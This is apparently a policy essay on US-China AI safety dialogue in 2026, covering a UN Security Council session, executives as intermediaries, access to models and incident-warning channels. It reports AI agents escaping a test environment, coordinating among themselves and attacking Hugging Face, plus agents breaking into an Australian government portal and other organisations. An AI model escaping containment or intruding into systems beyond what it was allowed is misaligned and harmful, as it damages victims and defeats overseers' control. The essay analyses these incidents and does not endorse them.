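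According to Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Concordia can help with the second question because it tracks what Chinese developers publish about safety. It can't answer the first, which is for Beijing and the Chinese developers to decide. OpenAI's staff couldn't offer an American slowdown either, because President Trump had rejected one a few weeks earlier.

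The engineers' private questions about whether both countries could slow down together suggested that the American calls for a slowdown were sincere. Chinese state media had described those calls as a plot to hold China back, but engineers asking in private have less reason to pretend than a chief executive writing for the public. A Chinese official would still have to hear about the questions from Concordia and believe the account.

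### The Security Council session

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened a meeting on AI and international security. Reuters reported beforehand that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had been invited to make statements. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, one Reuters source said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend, but that plans could still change. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who welcomed the invitation as a sign of Chinese companies' growing role.

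Neither company appears to have spoken. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes statements by the scientist Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists the same four as the invited speakers. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so it is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese company that spoke.

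Chinese authorities have reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, but that can't fully explain the absence, because Amodei spoke by video link, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* ("No Agreement on AI at the UN Summit"). Reuters observed that the heads of China's leading developers have rarely said in public that AI systems might deceive people or evade control. They may not believe it, or they may prefer to leave the subject to their government. An American who already suspects a hidden programme will probably interpret their silence as concealment.

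The three executives who did speak made different proposals, and each had a business interest in his own.

| Speaker | Proposals | Business interest |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; rapid incident reports; secure channels for sharing new threats | OpenAI can afford testing that smaller competitors can't |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments; common tests; notification of serious incidents | The same applies to Anthropic |
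| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of the full record of what an AI agent did; more use of open-source AI | Hugging Face distributes open models |

The proposals may still be sound, but Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that extensive testing and verification favour a few well-funded companies. A government considering the proposals would want to hear from developers who can't afford such measures.

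Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each new release safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). American officials could hardly have made such statements, given their government's position. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, told the same meeting that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or create new global governance structures, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

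That open disagreement gives Chinese officials who think Washington and the companies share one plan a reason to doubt it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, nevertheless used his speech to accuse "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony through monopoly, and said technology giants should submit to the law and public oversight.

OpenAI had announced in August that it was pausing part of its training for two weeks. Because a pause costs money and a promise to slow down does not, this is better evidence of caution than anything Altman told the Council. But the pause followed the escape of OpenAI's own agents, and a company would pause after such an escape to protect itself, whether or not it was willing to let a Chinese competitor catch up.

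The executives' influence on the official talks is also hard to see. Roytburg notes that Treasury Secretary Bessent's proposal for an incident channel resembles Amodei's. But Bessent had met his Chinese counterpart three days before Amodei spoke, so the speech can't have been the source, although Anthropic may have suggested the idea privately. In May, as Trump arrived in Beijing for his summit with Xi, OpenAI proposed a global AI governance body that would include the United States and China, The Star reported. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

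### What a company's own government allows

An American developer that wants to talk to Chinese experts has to keep its own government's goodwill, and the events of 2026 show how quickly it can lose that goodwill.

In June, the Commerce Department banned foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it worried that people could get around the models' safeguards. The ban came only weeks after Trump had signalled a largely hands-off approach to testing (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, 2026). Anthropic took both models offline worldwide, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, and later changed them to meet the government's objections. Officials separately asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

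Five Democratic senators complained about this "unpredictable approach" and warned that customers might switch to foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). The same unpredictability makes a company a poor partner in dialogue. If Anthropic had promised a foreign laboratory in May that they could run joint tests on Fable 5, it could not have kept that promise in June.

The companies asked for more consistency, and the White House planned to discuss a new framework for voluntary safety tests with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on 4 August. Clearer rules would help a developer know what it may tell foreigners, but some of the framework's benchmarks would stay confidential. A developer that relies on secret government tests can tell a Chinese colleague that its model passed but not what the test was, so the colleague has little reason to give the result much weight.

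Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models until the Pentagon rejected the company's terms as an infringement on military authority. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a threat to the American supply chain and blacklisted it, and Anthropic sued. In mid-September, with the case still in court, Anthropic's Tom Brown discussed AI safety with the Pentagon's technology chief and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Lutnick had said earlier that month that the company had "gotten religion" and repaired its relations with the government, but the Pentagon replied that the blacklisting stood.

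Asia Society's analysts worried that Beijing would come to see American developers as part of the national-security state. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon is fairly good evidence that the company is independent, because a company acting simply as an arm of the military would have had no reason to accept being blacklisted. The lawsuit is much weaker evidence of what the American military will do, since the Pentagon can buy AI from other developers. Amodei also wants to keep powerful chips from China, so a Chinese official could accept that Anthropic is independent and still regard it as hostile.

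The dispute also limits Anthropic's ability to relay information back from China. Officials who already consider the company a security threat are unlikely to trust its account of a conversation with Chinese engineers, and may even treat the conversation as further proof that it is a threat.

### Who can examine whose models

Americans can study many Chinese models without permission because developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to Maxwell. Chinese experts can't study the leading American models this way because the developers don't publish the weights. Anthropic also decides who can use Mythos, the model that worries China's security ministry most.

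This leaves Beijing more dependent on company contacts than Washington is. To learn how dangerous Mythos is, Chinese officials have to rely on intelligence, what Anthropic publishes, or requests like the one in Singapore. The European Union has more leverage. Tech Brew reported that from August 2026 the EU could demand access to the riskiest models under its AI Act and fine developers up to 3% of their global revenue if they refused, though Tech Brew doubted that developers would always comply. China has no comparable power over a company that does no business there.

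Published weights show Americans what a released model can do, but not how its developer trained it or what the developer has kept back. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips and of distilling American models. Bloomberg could not establish how many of those chips the government thought Moonshot had, but had earlier reported that the company used about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba. Moonshot's staff could quickly settle the question, but they would be foolish to do so if the answer might be used as evidence against them.

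Chinese experts could learn something about an American model without getting the model itself. They could choose test questions for the developer to run on its own servers, and the developer could return only the scores, which would be of little use for distillation. The experts would control what they measured, as the Americans did with their seismometers in Kazakhstan. But they would have to trust that the company had tested the model it actually uses, and the company would need the US government's permission to reveal what the model can do.

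The American advantage in access could also shrink. The Trump administration has discussed requiring companies to disclose when they use Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers are reportedly investigating companies that do. These steps have ordinary security reasons, but if they discourage companies from using Chinese models, fewer American engineers will know from daily work how good those models are.

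### Would a company warn a government in time?

Companies run the systems that might escape, so they should be the first to notice an escape. But in two incidents in the summer of 2026, both involving OpenAI, companies did not provide quick warning.

OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

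The delay began because OpenAI failed to detect the attack, so it could not have warned anyone during those three days. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If the target had been a Chinese state laboratory, Chinese investigators would have had a week to trace the attack to American computers, and no American could have told them that it was an accident.

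Delangue told the Security Council that when Hugging Face was defending itself against an attack, his team first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Those safeguards presumably could not distinguish repelling an attack from planning one. The team switched to an open Chinese model, which had fewer restrictions, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Criminals can use the same model just as freely, but in this case a Chinese developer helped an American company against American AI without the two companies having to communicate.

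Disclosure took longer in the Australian case. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a government portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September, at least twelve weeks later. That same day, Altman spoke at the Security Council and called for rapid incident reports.

Those weeks combine the time OpenAI took to notice the intrusion, the time it took to tell the Australian government, and the time the government took to tell the public. Better monitoring would shorten only the first, and a legal duty to report would shorten only the second. OpenAI is not responsible for the third, and a government may have good reasons to repair a system before describing how someone broke into it.

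The problem extends beyond one company. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

Both of OpenAI's victims were in friendly countries. A company that discovered its agent inside a Chinese network would have more reasons to hesitate to contact the victim. Its lawyers would ask whether export law allowed it to send technical details to China, and its executives would probably want US government approval before calling anyone. They might also fear that the Chinese government would treat the call as a confession.

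A direct line between companies could still be worth having beside the official one. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the incident channel, that an official alert has to pass six steps that each work 80% of the time, which gives it a 26% chance of being useful. A direct call needs only three: the developer notices, it decides to call, and the victim acts on the warning. At the same 80% per step, it works 51% of the time. If both routes are open and share only the first step, the chance that at least one succeeds is

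$$0.8 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.8^5)(1 - 0.8^2)\right] \approx 0.61.$$

Adding the second route more than doubles the chance of a useful warning. But if developers notice only a quarter of incidents in time, the chance with both routes falls to 19%, because companies can warn quickly only after they have found out what their own systems are doing.

### Chief executives as go-betweens

Political leaders increasingly invite technology executives to their meetings. France invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the G7 leaders in June 2026, which Brookings calls unprecedented. When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump dined at the White House with Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

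In July 2025 the Norwegian newspaper Dagens Næringsliv described how Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia, had replaced Musk as Beijing's favourite link to Washington after Musk fell out with Trump (*Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*, "Nvidia Chief Replaces Musk as China's Bridge-Builder to the US"). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said Chinese leaders saw business executives as a counterweight to the hawks in Washington.

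Huang had unusual access on both sides. Lutnick called him early in Trump's term to offer direct contact with the president, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. In July 2025 Huang met Trump, won permission to resume selling H20 chips to China, and was in Beijing within days. He also attended the Trump–Xi summits in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

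The H20 decision shows that an executive can get results, and that those results are likely to favor the executive's own company. Dagens Næringsliv put the Chinese market's value to Nvidia at $17 billion. Huang argued that the United States benefits when Chinese developers depend on American technology, which may be true, but he would have had reason to argue it even if it weren't. Chinese leaders could learn from him how Trump felt about chip sales, but he was a less obvious source on how frontier models behave, because Nvidia mainly sells the chips other companies use to train them.

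On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a businesswoman known to Huang of gathering information for Beijing. She had worked for Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026) reports that Reuters could not verify the allegations and that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy, although the FBI was investigating. Singapore said its inquiry concerned suspected commercial offences. China's Foreign Ministry called the claim "purely unsubstantiated" and a smear, according to the Global Times article *Nvidia founder Jensen Huang’s abrupt resignation amid politically charged ‘Chinese spy’ allegations*.

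Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia gave no specific reason. No public evidence shows that he knowingly took part in an intelligence operation, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*.

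Whatever the investigators find, a channel that consists of one person can close suddenly. Musk lost his place by quarreling with the president, and Huang stopped being useful as a link when he left his job. The official talks were more durable. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a week after the resignation, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite the scandal and new friction over chips.

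The damage may be greater among other executives. Those who have watched Huang's case may fear looking compromised, as many of the China experts in Cerny and Truex's study did, and decide that discussing AI safety in Beijing isn't worth the suspicion, even if the allegations turn out to be false. If the allegations are true, Americans will have learned that a go-between with access to valuable secrets is also an attractive target for spies. Briefing executives on espionage and having a second person at meetings would reduce that risk without ending the contact.

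### Knowledge without a mandate

A foreign government that listens to one American executive hears one company's view. On 15 September Altman and Huang told a conference in San Francisco that AI companies would pace their technology safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times. Eight days later Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He may have meant that companies can manage for now while governments prepare, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder which statement reflected his real view.

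Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact between OpenAI and DeepSeek to delay their next models could count as such an agreement, even if both companies wanted it. OpenAI has been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but discussing how to test a model is easier to defend legally than agreeing when to release it. Governments would therefore probably have to order or approve a slowdown, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to.

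The lack of a mandate matters less when nobody has to promise anything. Engineers can compare test methods or describe how an agent escaped its test environment, and listeners can check much of what they say by running the same test. Commercial interest distorts these exchanges less than advice about chip sales or regulation, though a company may still leave out its most embarrassing failures.

Developers could do more if both governments told them in advance what they may share. For an incident, that could be the basic details that a first official alert would contain. If a developer were allowed to send those details straight to a victim in the other country, with a copy to its own government, it would not have to spend a week getting legal advice while its AI agents were still inside the victim's network.
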